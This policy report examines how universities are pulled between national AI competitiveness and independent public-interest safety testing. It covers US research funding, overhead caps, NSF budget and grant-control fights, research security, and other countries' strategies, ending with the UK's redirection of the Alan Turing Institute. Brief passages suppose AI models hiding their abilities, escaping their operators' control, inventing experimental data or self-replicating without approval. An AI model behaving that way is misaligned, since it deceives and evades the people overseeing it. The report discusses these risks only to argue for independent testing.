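# Universities and AI: serving national competitiveness and public-interest safety

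## What are universities asked to do about AI, and why might the tasks conflict?

Universities have worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. They train many of its researchers and publish much of its basic science, and more recently some of their staff have begun to test the systems that companies sell. Governments expect this work to strengthen their country's economy, technology and security against rivals (the *competitiveness mandate*). Members of the public, lawmakers and many researchers also expect universities to study and test the risks of AI and publish the results for everyone's benefit, even when those results embarrass someone (the *public-interest safety mandate*).

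Under the competitiveness mandate, an engineering department might take a grant to cut the electricity that AI chips use, so that domestic firms can build models more cheaply than foreign ones. In the same week, a professor on that project could also be working under the safety mandate, with a computer science group that tests whether a company's newest chatbot will help a user plan a cyberattack. The group would then publish the result and name the company.

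Governments openly ask universities to serve national competitiveness. *National AI Security Strategies* (Glass, Kaya-Kaşıkcı and colleagues, 2025) found that many countries launched or updated national AI strategies between 2020 and 2024 and gave their universities explicit roles in them. In the United States, President Trump wrote to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in March 2025 to ask how the country could become "the unrivaled world leader" in critical technologies, and he listed AI first among his examples. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026) includes the letter and Kratsios's reply.

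### How a research university pays for its work

Researchers often face pressure through their funding. US universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics in *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal government paid 55% of that, universities themselves about 26%, nonprofit organisations 5.7%, businesses 5.4%, and state and local governments 5.2%.

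Computer and information sciences, the closest category to AI, came to about $4 billion. The federal share was higher there, at roughly 66%, and the business share was just under 5%. The Department of Defense alone supplied about $1.2 billion, a little under half of the federal money in the field.

By these totals, the government gives universities far more money than the technology industry does, though worries about academic independence tend to start with companies. The totals cover only spending on organised research, so they leave out a professor's consulting fees or shares in a start-up. An average over 925 institutions can also easily hide a single laboratory that depends on one company's money.

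Most federal money for university research comes through competitive grants, in which researchers propose projects and an agency picks the ones it thinks best. Each grant covers *direct costs*, which belong to one project, such as a student's stipend or a piece of equipment. It also covers *indirect costs*, which are the project's share of things the whole campus uses, such as buildings, electricity, data storage and the staff who deal with regulations. Calculating each project's share separately would be tedious, so every few years the university and the government agree on a rate for indirect costs.

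A rate of 50% sounds as if half the grant disappears into overheads. It doesn't, because the rate applies to the direct costs and not to the total. If every direct cost counts, $100,000 of research brings in another $50,000, and overheads make up a third of the $150,000. Usually the share is lower still, since federal rules leave items such as equipment and tuition out of the calculation. The Association of American Universities, in *Breaking Down the Costs of Federal Research at Universities* (2022), gave the example of a medical research grant with $450,000 in direct costs, of which $365,000 counts:

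indirect costs = 50% × $365,000 = $182,500

The whole grant then comes to $632,500, and overheads are about 29% of it. *Calculating Indirect Cost Recovery*, from the University of California, gives an example with larger exclusions, in which the same 50% rate makes overheads only 23% of the grant.

These rates are now politically contested. Kratsios calls them a "substantial tax on research budgets" (quoted in McKenzie, 2026, *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*). Universities answer that research requires laboratories and power, and that the government has capped the administrative part of the rate at 26% since 1991. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, announced a flat cap of 15% on the whole rate, and three other agencies followed. On the grant above, a 15% rate would pay $54,750 and leave the university $127,750 short.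 Courts blocked the caps (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*). Universities with rates of 60% or more had a great deal to lose. Because indirect cost payments fund shared buildings and servers, a cut of this kind can also affect researchers who have never held a federal grant.

Companies usually give universities money through a contract or as a gift. In a *sponsored research agreement*, the funder pays for a defined project and may negotiate rights over data, patents or publication. Columbia University tells its staff in *Can my agreement be a gift?* that a sponsor may get exclusive patents, copyrights, and early or exclusive knowledge of the results. With an *unrestricted gift*, the university does not owe the donor a contracted result. Columbia forbids donors to steer research "towards particular results or point of view" or to receive data or patents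 in return. Harvard University's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards* describes a university's accountability for a gift as "more moral than legal" and adds that donors can rarely get their money back.

Formally, a gift leaves researchers much freer than a contract does. But they may still depend on the donor for future funding, and the donor can decline to renew the gift without giving a reason.

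Tuition mainly pays for teaching, but it also helps pay professors who both teach and do research. Together with endowment income and other revenue, it gives a university some money that no outside sponsor controls. A university with enough of this money can continue a project after a sponsor withdraws. The amount varies widely. Duraisamy (2026), in *Research Funding @ US Universities*, reports that Harvard, Pennsylvania and Michigan cover 35% of their research spending themselves, while Georgia Tech depends on the federal government for about 79%.

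Universities can't freely direct all of the research money they count as their own. Of the $30.2 billion they reported in 2024, $7.1 billion was indirect costs that they had failed to recover from sponsors, as the center's table *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds* shows. Most sponsors outside the federal government pay lower overhead rates than federal agencies do, so a university may have to cover part of the cost of research that a company or foundation asks for.

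### The 1945 settlement

In the United States, the idea that government should pay for academic research while scientists largely choose the questions goes back to 1945. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had run the government's wartime research office, set it out in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a report to President Truman. Bush (1945) argued that new medicines, weapons and industries all depend on new basic knowledge. He thought universities were the best place to look for it because they were under the least pressure to produce immediate results. He wrote that progress came from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice".

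Bush wanted a new public agency to run on five principles. It should have stable funds over several years. Its leaders should have an interest in research and a talent for promoting it. It should fund outside organisations and run no laboratories of its own. Universities should keep control of their policies, their staff, and the method and scope of their research, which he called "of the utmost importance". The agency should answer to the President and Congress.

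He wanted science to bring full employment and a stronger military, and he proposed that the same agency should support long-range military research. The settlement is a bet that the country will become stronger if the government lets scientists choose their own research. As long as a government believes this, the competitiveness mandate supports academic freedom. Once officials decide that rivals are winning by picking research targets, they have a reason to start picking topics too.

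Bush also wrote that in some areas "the public interest is acute", but private money alone will not pay for enough research. This argument now supports the safety mandate because it applies to product tests that might embarrass the company selling the product.

The government never fully followed Bush's plan. Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation (NSF), and by then the health, atomic energy and naval research agencies had built up their own programmes, as France Córdova, a later NSF director, recounts in her foreword to the anniversary edition of Bush's report. The President, not the foundation's board, got the power to appoint its director. So scientists have mostly chosen their own questions, but within fields that politicians and agencies decide to fund. Kratsios wants to change this arrangement. His 2026 report recommends investing more directly in individual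 scientists and in new kinds of research organisation, while the government sets clear scientific goals.

### Where the mandates collide, and where they agree

Serving national competitiveness and serving public-interest safety can conflict when universities choose research topics. A research group has limited people and computing time, and a doctoral student who spends four years making models cheaper to run is not studying why models mislead their users. A government can shift this balance without banning safety research, simply by funding other work. Glass and colleagues describe how governments attach conditions to AI funding so that research agendas fit strategic objectives, and how this strains academic independence. They judge the influence to be most direct in Asia and more indirect in the United States.

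The tasks can also conflict over speed. Somebody racing a rival sees every extra month of testing as a loss. Kratsios argues that American regulators have become good at weighing the risks of action but blind to the harm done by inaction. If an AI tool finds tumours earlier, for example, holding it back for another year of tests also harms patients. The case for caution is strongest when nobody can undo a mistake. With an *open-weight model*, outsiders can download the trained parameters and run the model themselves, so the developer cannot recall the copies if somebody later finds a dangerous flaw. But safety researchers also have a reason to hurry, because a careful test is much less useful if it comes out after the company has replaced the model.

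The tasks can also conflict over secrecy. A country or company that wants to stay ahead would rather keep its methods out of journals that rivals can read, but safety findings protect the public only if people outside the company hear about them. Many American universities have rules on secrecy in research. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* lets a sponsor delay a paper by up to 90 days to review it or file for patents, provided there is no reason to expect an attempt to suppress it. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* gives no sponsor a veto over publication. The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* also bars classified and secret research.

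American law also gives universities a practical reason to keep their research open. Export controls restrict the sharing of sensitive technology with foreigners, but they exempt fundamental research, which is roughly research that researchers are free to publish. Arizona State University warns its staff that accepting limits on publication, other than short permitted delays, may forfeit the exemption and expose the university to substantial penalties.

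Still, a delay in publication proves little on its own. A researcher who has found a reliable way around a chatbot's safeguards may well want to tell the company before publishing, because immediate publication would give attackers the method. Who decides when the researcher can publish matters more than the delay itself.

The most awkward conflict is between loyalty to a funder and candour about its products. Suppose a department gets a large gift every year from an AI company, and one of its professors finds a serious fault in that company's model. Even if the company says nothing, colleagues can see that a harsh paper might put the gift at risk, and no publication clause covers that pressure. How much company money changes academic work in practice is an empirical question, which the incentive alone cannot settle. The same worry applies to governments. A ministry that has built its AI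 strategy around one national company may not welcome university research showing that the company's model is unsafe.

The two mandates still overlap considerably. A hospital will not want diagnostic software that invents symptoms, and a bank will not want an assistant that sends money to the wrong account. Research that makes these systems more reliable makes them both safer and easier to sell. Both mandates also require people who understand how the models work.

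Competitiveness and safety align most when a fault harms the buyer, because buyers complain and take their money elsewhere. They align less when the fault harms someone else. For example, a model that writes convincing scam emails harms the recipients but works well for the customer who sends them. Companies have much less commercial reason to fix such faults, so this is where the public most needs testers who do not depend on the sale.

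### Five tests of independence

*Independent evaluation* means testing of an AI system by people whom its developer does not control and cannot silence. Working at a university does not guarantee this independence. Evaluators can come under pressure at several points, and five questions help to identify them.

| Test | An example of passing | An example of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | A public body with no stake in the model funds the work. | The developer pays, and decides on renewal after reading the results. |
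| Who grants access? | The team downloads an open-weight model and needs nobody's permission. | The team works through an account that the developer can close. |
| Who controls publication? | The developer may comment for 60 days but has no veto. | The developer must approve the paper. |
| What do the evaluators stand to gain? | No team member has shares in, fees from or a job offer from any AI company. | The lead evaluator owns shares in the developer, or in its main rival. |
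| Who can punish them? | The developer has promised a *safe harbour*: no lawsuits or account bans over good-faith testing. | An official can cancel the team's grant because the findings are unwelcome. |

A finding that fails a test may still be correct. A *conflict of interest* is a stake that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator who owns shares in a company may still report on it honestly, but readers have to take more of the report on trust.

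A project can also easily pass one test and fail another. An American team that tests a private company's model on a federal grant does well on the question of who pays, because the developer doesn't control the money. But in May 2026 the White House budget office proposed rules that would subject grants to more political review and make it easier to cancel projects that do not fit the president's priorities. Under such rules, the team would have more to fear from the government than from the company. Knott (2026) reports in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* that the White House cannot finalise its rules before mid-December, though the NSF and the Education Department have meanwhile proposed similar ones.

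## How do national AI strategies shape what universities study?

A national AI strategy is largely a plan for changing what researchers can get money to study. Governments seldom tell professors directly what to work on. Suppose a computer scientist wants to study why chatbots sometimes mislead their users. Once a research agency has a budget, it publishes *calls for proposals*, which invite researchers to apply for money on a stated subject, and her project has to fit one of them. Some of the budget may go to new kinds of research organisation that she doesn't belong to. Any grant she wins comes with conditions, and officials may be able to cancel it. Immigration and security rules also limit which students and foreign colleagues can work with her.

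In the United States, the Trump administration has changed, or tried to change, all of these since 2025.

### American priorities since 2025

In July 2025, the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, whose introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance". Officials argued that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted the introduction with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025).

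The plan still includes a fair amount of safety research. Officials asked DARPA, the military's agency for high-risk research, to start a programme on three subjects with help from NSF. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *Control* means keeping a model within the limits its operators set. *Adversarial robustness* is a model's ability to hold up when somebody deliberately tries to make it fail. Officials also wanted these subjects to have priority in the next national plan for AI research.

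America's AI Action Plan calls on the government's standards agency and its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to write guidelines for federal agencies that evaluate AI systems. It also calls for agencies and researchers to meet at least twice a year to compare methods, and for NSF and the Department of Energy to fund sites for testing AI in farming, transport and health care. The plan directly invites universities to help run a hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for security holes and other weaknesses.

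LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, welcomed the Action Plan's interpretability proposals as useful for the security of the most advanced models. It also noted that the science of evaluating AI is "still in its infancy". That is a reason to involve universities, which are good at working out how to measure things. But the plan made recommendations without a budget, so professors couldn't apply to it for funding.

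The next large initiative had a narrower purpose. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The mission treats AI mainly as a tool for studying other things, so it suits a chemist who wants a model to predict how a new alloy behaves inside a fusion reactor, but not a computer scientist who wants to know why chatbots mislead people.

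The mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money would come out of NSF, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios said at the same hearing that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Unless agencies relabel AI work they already pay for, other research has to shrink.

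The day before that hearing, the White House released Kratsios's report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, and a memo on research priorities for the 2028 fiscal year, which agencies are supposed to follow when they write their budget requests. In the memo, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, ask for more basic research and a larger share of money for the physical sciences, computer science and engineering. They list national missions in AI (the Genesis mission), quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors.

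In a separate part of the memo that covers AI in more detail, Kratsios and Vought say agencies should fund research that uses AI to make discoveries, models trained for particular sciences, better scientific datasets, and automated laboratories where AI systems plan and run experiments. They do not include research on AI safety or the testing of AI systems among the priority areas. The nearest entries are a branch of mathematics that measures how far to trust a computed result, and robots that work reliably outside the laboratory. The memo's long passage on evaluation is about which ways of funding science work best, rather than how to test AI systems.

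Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to prefer "work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own", to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". This makes sense for large general-purpose models, because a federal grant to build a chatbot slightly worse than those already on sale would be a poor use of public money. American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development of all kinds, by the report's count, more than three times what government and higher education spend together.

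The same reasoning works much less well for independent evaluation. Companies test their own models, but they have little reason to pay for tests they can't influence. Elsewhere in the memo, Kratsios and Vought say that federal money belongs where the benefits are "broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately", which echoes Bush's case for public funding. Public safety testing fits that description well, so by their own standard independent testing should have been a strong candidate for the list.

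An agency can still pay for safety research out of its general computer science budget even though the memo's list omits the subject, and officials can still use the Action Plan's proposals. But a safety researcher can no longer cite the memo to support her proposal when an agency has to choose between it and one on automated laboratories.

Under the memo, agencies should also give priority to projects that bring in money from companies, foundations, states or foreign partners, because such contributions "signal market validation". A team working on batteries can probably find a manufacturer to contribute, but a team that wants to publish the faults of a company's chatbot will have trouble finding a corporate backer and will probably need a foundation.

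### The fight over the 2027 budget

Research priorities matter less if NSF lacks the money to fund them. The agency had $8.75 billion in 2026. In April 2026, the administration asked for less than half of that in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, puts the request at $3.96 billion, a cut of 55%, in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and says the remaining money would be concentrated on AI, quantum research and the Genesis Mission.

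The request would also close the NSF directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences. This could affect AI safety research, because some safety questions are about people, such as whether users notice when a chatbot gives a confident wrong answer, and psychologists and economists are often the right researchers to study them. A government could cut this kind of work while increasing its spending on AI.

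The cuts also seem inconsistent with the later memo. The American Institute of Physics, which runs a science policy news service, reported that the budget request would cut NSF's funding for mathematical and physical sciences by 67%. Since NSF as a whole would lose 55%, the share going to those fields would fall. Three months later, Kratsios and Vought told agencies to raise that share. The memo applies to the following year, so the White House may have changed its position, but a department head planning a hire would have a hard time knowing which document to rely on.

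Congress has so far refused the deepest cuts. In May, the House committee approved a bill that would cut science agencies by less than the president wanted, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science societies. The bill would give NSF $7 billion, 20% less than in 2026. The Senate committee published its draft in November after a long delay, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). That draft would increase NSF's funding slightly, to about $8.83 billion.

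People defending NSF's budget mostly appeal to the competitiveness mandate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, justifies the money by the need to stay at the forefront of AI, quantum science and manufacturing. The Association of American Universities objected that the House figure was too low to keep up with China, which recently overtook the United States in research spending. This argument is probably a good tactic, and a larger NSF budget also leaves more room for safety research. But relying on it makes it harder for universities to object later when the government wants them to serve competitiveness in return.

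Two months into the fiscal year, there is still no final budget, and a stopgap law keeps agencies running until 11 December. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a bill that would combine another stopgap with the annual defence policy act (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

Researchers benefit from a final budget only if the agency spends it. By mid-April, NSF had made 613 awards in fiscal year 2026, about a fifth of the usual number at that point, and had given out about a third of the usual money, according to Grant Witness figures cited in APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). When lawmakers asked Kratsios in July about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, he said he didn't know the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative"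 about what it funds. The White House had earlier cancelled NSF's whole construction budget for 2025, a step that senior senators called illegal, according to AIP.

Delays at a funding agency change what people study even if the money eventually arrives. A professor who expected a grant in March and still doesn't have it in July can't promise a doctoral student five years of support, and the student may well take a company's offer instead.

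Widder (2026), who has spent much of his career arguing for the National Science Foundation, reviews twenty years of its budgets in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*. He concludes that the agency's standing within the executive branch has collapsed, while the appropriations committees never stopped defending it. That split helps explain the administration's other methods. Quinn (2026), in *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More*, argues that officials who couldn't get Congress to cut the research agencies turned to changing how the agencies spend their money.

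### New calls for proposals and new organisations

NSF began to rearrange its funding in the summer of 2026. In August it opened calls for more than $1.5 billion of basic research. On 10 September Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, explained the wider plan in an open letter, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). He wrote that the agency is merging its many calls into fewer, simpler ones, each with a single purpose: discovery, turning discoveries into products, shared equipment, or training.

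Stone distinguishes research that scientists propose out of their own curiosity from research that NSF directs towards a goal. He promises that when NSF directs research, it will set the objective but "never the method". Directed research will include prizes, payments for reaching technical targets, and a series of "Grand Research Challenges" linked to national missions.

Broad funding calls have an advantage and a drawback for AI safety researchers. A researcher can propose interpretability work under a general computer science call without waiting for a dedicated one. But her proposal then competes with projects on faster chips and better databases, and the review panel may include nobody who works on safety. A dedicated call reserves money for its subject and usually has reviewers who know the field.

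Some changes to federal grants could help a researcher who wants to test a current chatbot. NSF is expanding small grants with applications of a few pages and fast decisions. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to decide on such grants in less than a month. According to the White House report, some ordinary federal grants take nearly two years from application to award, and by then the chatbot will no longer be available. NSF is also making more grants of five years or longer, which suit slow work on how models function.

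NSF will also try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of a panel would reject. The argument for them is that committees tend to make cautious choices, and an unusual idea that one reviewer strongly supports may be worth more than a dull one that nobody objects to. Golden tickets could easily help an unfashionable safety project, but they also give individual reviewers more power, so it matters more who appoints those reviewers.

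The most visible new organisations are the X-Labs, which NSF launched in May 2026. Each is an independent team of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs that works on one technical problem for a limited time and receives money as it reaches agreed milestones. NSF plans to invest $1.5 billion in X-Labs over the next decade, in addition to the $1.5 billion for the August calls. In September it invited proposals on AI for physical systems and announced two further topics, biological sequences and the physical limits of computation.

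Universities have worried that such organisations will replace them, but judging by the funding, that is some way off. If NSF spread the $1.5 billion evenly over ten years, the X-Labs would cost $150 million a year, less than 2% of the agency's 2026 budget. Stone calls universities "indispensable" and writes that the new organisations will complement them. Still, Quinn counts the X-Labs among the administration's efforts to strengthen research outside universities, and Kratsios's report criticises dependence on "a narrow set of legacy institutions".

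Payment by milestone is awkward for some safety research. A team building a robot hand can agree in advance that the hand should pick up an egg by March, but a team looking for unknown faults in a model can't say what it will find. If it finds nothing, the model may be safe or the tests may be bad. NSF could address this by, for example, hiding known faults in a set of models and paying a team according to how many it detects.

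Universities have rules against sponsors' vetoes, and they also give senior staff tenure, which makes it hard to dismiss them for an unwelcome paper. An independent laboratory set up for a fixed term has such protections only if its contracts include them.

On 8 October NSF announced further programmes and tied them to the White House report. It is setting up an Office of Metascience, which will run experiments on ways of reviewing and funding research and publish the results. NSF also promised to "harness super intelligence to accelerate discovery", again emphasising AI as a tool for science.

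### Who decides on a grant, and who can end it

US agencies usually award research grants through *peer review*, in which other researchers in the field score each proposal and agency staff choose among the best. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave political appointees the final say over grants and required awards to match his priorities, including his policies on race, gender and overhead costs. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that appointees would pick projects by personal interest, the American Physical Society's APS News (2025) reported. A White House spokesperson replied that the order "restores merit-based grantmaking".

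The rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 would write this power into regulation and also let appointees end existing grants (APS News, 2026). Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, protested. In August, congressional negotiators agreed on a stopgap budget that also put the rule on hold, according to *Funding deal could spare agencies another shutdown fight* (Fischler, 2026). The pause is temporary, and the Senate's draft for 2027 would neither extend it nor repeal the rule, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, though the draft would stop the government from lowering the overhead rates it has already agreed with universities.

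Kratsios defends the change by pointing to a decline in proposals for groundbreaking work, and says NSF will still choose on merit. His complaint is partly fair, since panels of established researchers can be hard on unusual ideas. Voters also can't remove a peer reviewer, and Bush himself wanted his research agency to answer to the President and Congress. But it isn't obvious why a political appointee would recognise an unusual idea in computer science better than a computer scientist would. A golden ticket addresses the same problem and leaves the choice with people who understand the proposal.

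Nobody outside the government seems to know how much political selection of grants already occurs. At the July hearing, Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat, said his office had information that the White House science office was taking part in reviews of individual NSF grants. Kratsios denied it. When McKenzie asked NSF whether appointees were involved in grant decisions, the agency didn't respond.

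The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, was one body that might have asked questions on the public's behalf, but the White House dismissed all of its members in 2026. Widder traces the board's weakness partly to a 2012 decision to stop requiring Senate confirmation of its members, and he faults researchers for accepting that change without understanding it.

The government can also put pressure on a whole university. In 2025 it proposed a deal under which the University of California, Los Angeles, would pay nearly $1.2 billion to get its terminated grants back. AIP's *The Week of Nov 24 2025* (2025) reports that a judge that November temporarily stopped the administration from fining the University of California or cutting its funds, and wrote that the pressure campaign violated the First Amendment. Although the dispute wasn't about AI, a freeze on a university's grants stops the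 work of its AI testers along with everyone else's, and a university president who fears a freeze has a reason to discourage anything that might annoy the government.

The power to cancel a grant midway matters to evaluators because it lets appointees wait for a project's results. If appointees could only choose among proposals, they would have to guess which projects would turn out embarrassing. Suppose a federally funded team finds that a model at the centre of the Genesis Mission invents experimental data. Under the proposed rule, an official could end the grant after the first paper and prevent the second.

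### Foreign students and foreign partners

American AI laboratories rely heavily on foreign doctoral students. Kratsios sees this partly as a weakness. According to his report, citizens fill a shrinking share of postgraduate places in science and engineering, and the memo calls for agencies to find and support "the best and brightest Americans". The administration has also tried to tighten the rules on foreign students. McKenzie's news service reported that a federal judge has since ruled that the Department of Homeland Security was trying to discourage the education of foreigners, which Congress had meant to encourage.

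In May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had links to institutions that support China's *military-civil fusion*, the policy of making civilian research serve the armed forces. A Chinese student can be refused entry solely because of where she did her undergraduate degree, whatever she now wants to study.

Such measures are part of *research security*, the rules meant to stop foreign governments from stealing sensitive research or secretly influencing researchers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars federal research funding for anyone in a foreign recruitment programme that the law classes as malign. When the United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the American government said it would not cover critical and emerging technologies.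 Since 2024, Canada has gone further in one respect by refusing federal grants for projects that advance certain technologies, including AI, if any researcher on the team has ties to a listed foreign institution connected with military or state security bodies.

The worry behind these rules is reasonable, because governments do steal research and the same model can write software for a hospital or a missile. But many of the rules make safety work harder because they depend much more on who a researcher works with than on what the project is about. The American exemption for fundamental research helps with export controls, but not for a Canadian professor whose co-author in China works at a listed university, even if they plan to publish all their results.

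Suppose a Canadian professor and a colleague in China want to develop a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities. Both countries would benefit, because a Chinese model that escapes its operators' control could harm people in Toronto as well as in Beijing. The Canadian professor would have to check her colleague's affiliations, ask a compliance office for advice, and accept some risk to her other grants. Many people in her position will sensibly work with someone in London instead, and the projects they never start won't appear in any statistics.

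Some safety research can do harm if shared. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is partly a guide to making one, and techniques that make a model more reliable also make it more useful to an army. It is probably safer to share methods of measurement, reports of accidents, and agreements on what nobody should build. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, for example, senior Chinese and Western researchers agreed, without needing to exchange any code, on a set of "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

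### China, Britain, Canada and the European Union

China uses its universities more directly. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In it, the council told universities to create AI degrees and AI schools and to admit more master's and doctoral students in the field. In 2018 the education ministry set a target of 50 AI schools, institutes or joint research centres by 2020, and in 2019 it approved undergraduate AI degrees at 35 universities. American officials can offer universities money to work on AI, but Chinese officials can also open departments themselves. This fits Glass and colleagues' finding that government influence on academic AI research is most direct in Asia.

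The 2017 plan also called for a system to supervise and assess the safety of AI, and Chinese institutions work on this. In 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute with close university ties, published with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. That year, Tsinghua University and other institutions also formed a network to represent China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes.

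The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and in official use it extends to political control. Rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese university can study whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but it seems much less likely to publish a study of what the models refuse to say about the Communist Party. China's example shows that a government can pursue AI leadership and fund safety research at once, but it provides little evidence about whether the researchers are allowed to embarrass that government.

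Britain has put £60 million of new public money into AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London (UCL), which, unlike the X-Labs, are inside universities. Staff in a university laboratory normally come under the university's own rules on publication and academic freedom, so a government that funds one gets those protections without having to design them. The chosen universities also now have funding they could lose, and British ministers have shown that they are willing to press an existing institute to change direction, as they did with the Alan Turing Institute.

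Canada was early to adopt a national AI strategy. In 2017 it gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research charity, which used it to support AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto and to pay for research chairs. A chair funds a researcher for several years and leaves her fairly free to change topics, which is close to what Bush had in mind and to Kratsios's wish to back individual scientists. In 2024 the government added C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute and asked CIFAR to run part of the research. Because CIFAR stands between the ministry and the researchers, a minister who dislikes a particular paper can't cancel the grant directly, but CIFAR can't protect researchers if the ministry stops paying.

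The European Union (EU) has tried to promote safety through a grant condition. In the standard application form for Horizon Europe, its main research programme, it has asked applicants who plan to develop or use AI to show that their systems will be technically robust and cope with errors. A team building a medical model, for example, has to think about failure before it gets the money. But the form can't make anyone do good safety research, and applicants quickly learn what to write. Like the US, the EU also wants scientists to use AI, and it published a strategy on this in October 2025.

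### Does the pursuit of leadership crowd out safety?

Critics say that these strategies push safety research aside. Governments reply that leadership, security and trust support each other. They argue that the country that leads in AI can set the standards everyone else follows. They also say that its armed forces and hospitals will only use systems they can rely on, so a government that wants to lead has to pay for research on reliability.

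The Action Plan is decent evidence for the second part of this argument. Officials wanted research on interpretability largely because commanders can't safely depend on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The government is a customer for these systems, so it cares about faults that would hurt it. A university group that works out how to read a model's internal activity for DARPA may help the public as much as it helps the agency.

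The argument about standards is weaker, because whether leadership produces caution depends on what the leading country wants. A leading country can set strict standards, but it may find that they slow its own companies down. The White House wants to lead, but it also complains that regulators overlook the harm caused by inaction.

Some evidence also suggests that national priorities crowd out safety research. Within a year of the Action Plan, the administration had issued a research memo that set detailed priorities for AI but did not include safety or testing. The memo also favours projects with company funding. However, priority documents don't show how much safety research would have happened without them. Showing crowding out would require tracking grants and finding that safety projects lost money as AI for science gained it. Even that comparison is difficult because NSF has been slow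 to award grants, so a safety project that went unfunded in 2026 may have been held up by the same delays as projects in unrelated fields.

The two sides are also partly talking about different research. The competitiveness mandate gives governments a good reason to fund work that protects the buyer, but much less reason to fund a study of how well a popular chatbot writes scam emails. Neither the Action Plan nor the 2028 memo sets aside money for academics to do and publish such studies.

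## What happened when the UK government redirected the Alan Turing Institute?

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding agency. It started with data science and added AI in 2017. It is a charity with its own trustees, so ministers can't simply give it orders.

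The government has a great deal of influence over the institute's income. The institute took in £45 million in the year to March 2024, most of it from the government, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). EPSRC has awarded it £100 million in core funding over five years. Spread evenly, that is £20 million a year, or about 44% of its 2023–24 income.

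The institute mostly worked on health, the environment and national security. More recently it did more work on ethics and responsible AI, including a report on how romance scammers use AI, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. In 2019 its policy researchers also wrote a guide to AI ethics and safety for British public bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body that EPSRC belongs to, says in *The Alan Turing Institute* that the institute can give "independent, impartial, and trusted advice" to government, industry and civil society. Giving such advice is close to the public-interest safety mandate, since impartial advisers sometimes have to tell a government things it doesn't want to hear.

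### Trouble before the minister's letter

The institute had serious problems before ministers stepped in. In 2023 it adopted a strategy called Turing 2.0, with "grand challenges" in health, the environment, and defence and national security. EPSRC's review panel (2024) found strong evidence of high-quality research but wanted changes to the institute's governance and leadership. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership team.

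In March 2025 the chief executive, Jean Innes, told the *Financial Times* that the institute would concentrate on a few problems. A month later its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects.

Roughly three months before the minister wrote to it, the institute announced that it would drop about four fifths of its projects. The letter alone therefore can't explain the cut, though officials may have applied pressure in private earlier.

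### The letter of July 2025

In early July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the Alan Turing Institute's trustees. He asked the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. Sovereign capabilities are, roughly, technologies that Britain can use without depending on foreign suppliers. Kyle wrote that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support these priorities, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He also wanted executives with a relevant background to lead the change.

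Kyle did not cut the institute's budget, but he made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter. He wrote that the institute should keep getting the money it needed for its reforms, and promised to hold research funding from defence and national security at its current level for three years. He also raised the possibility of reviewing the longer-term funding as early as 2026, as Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*.

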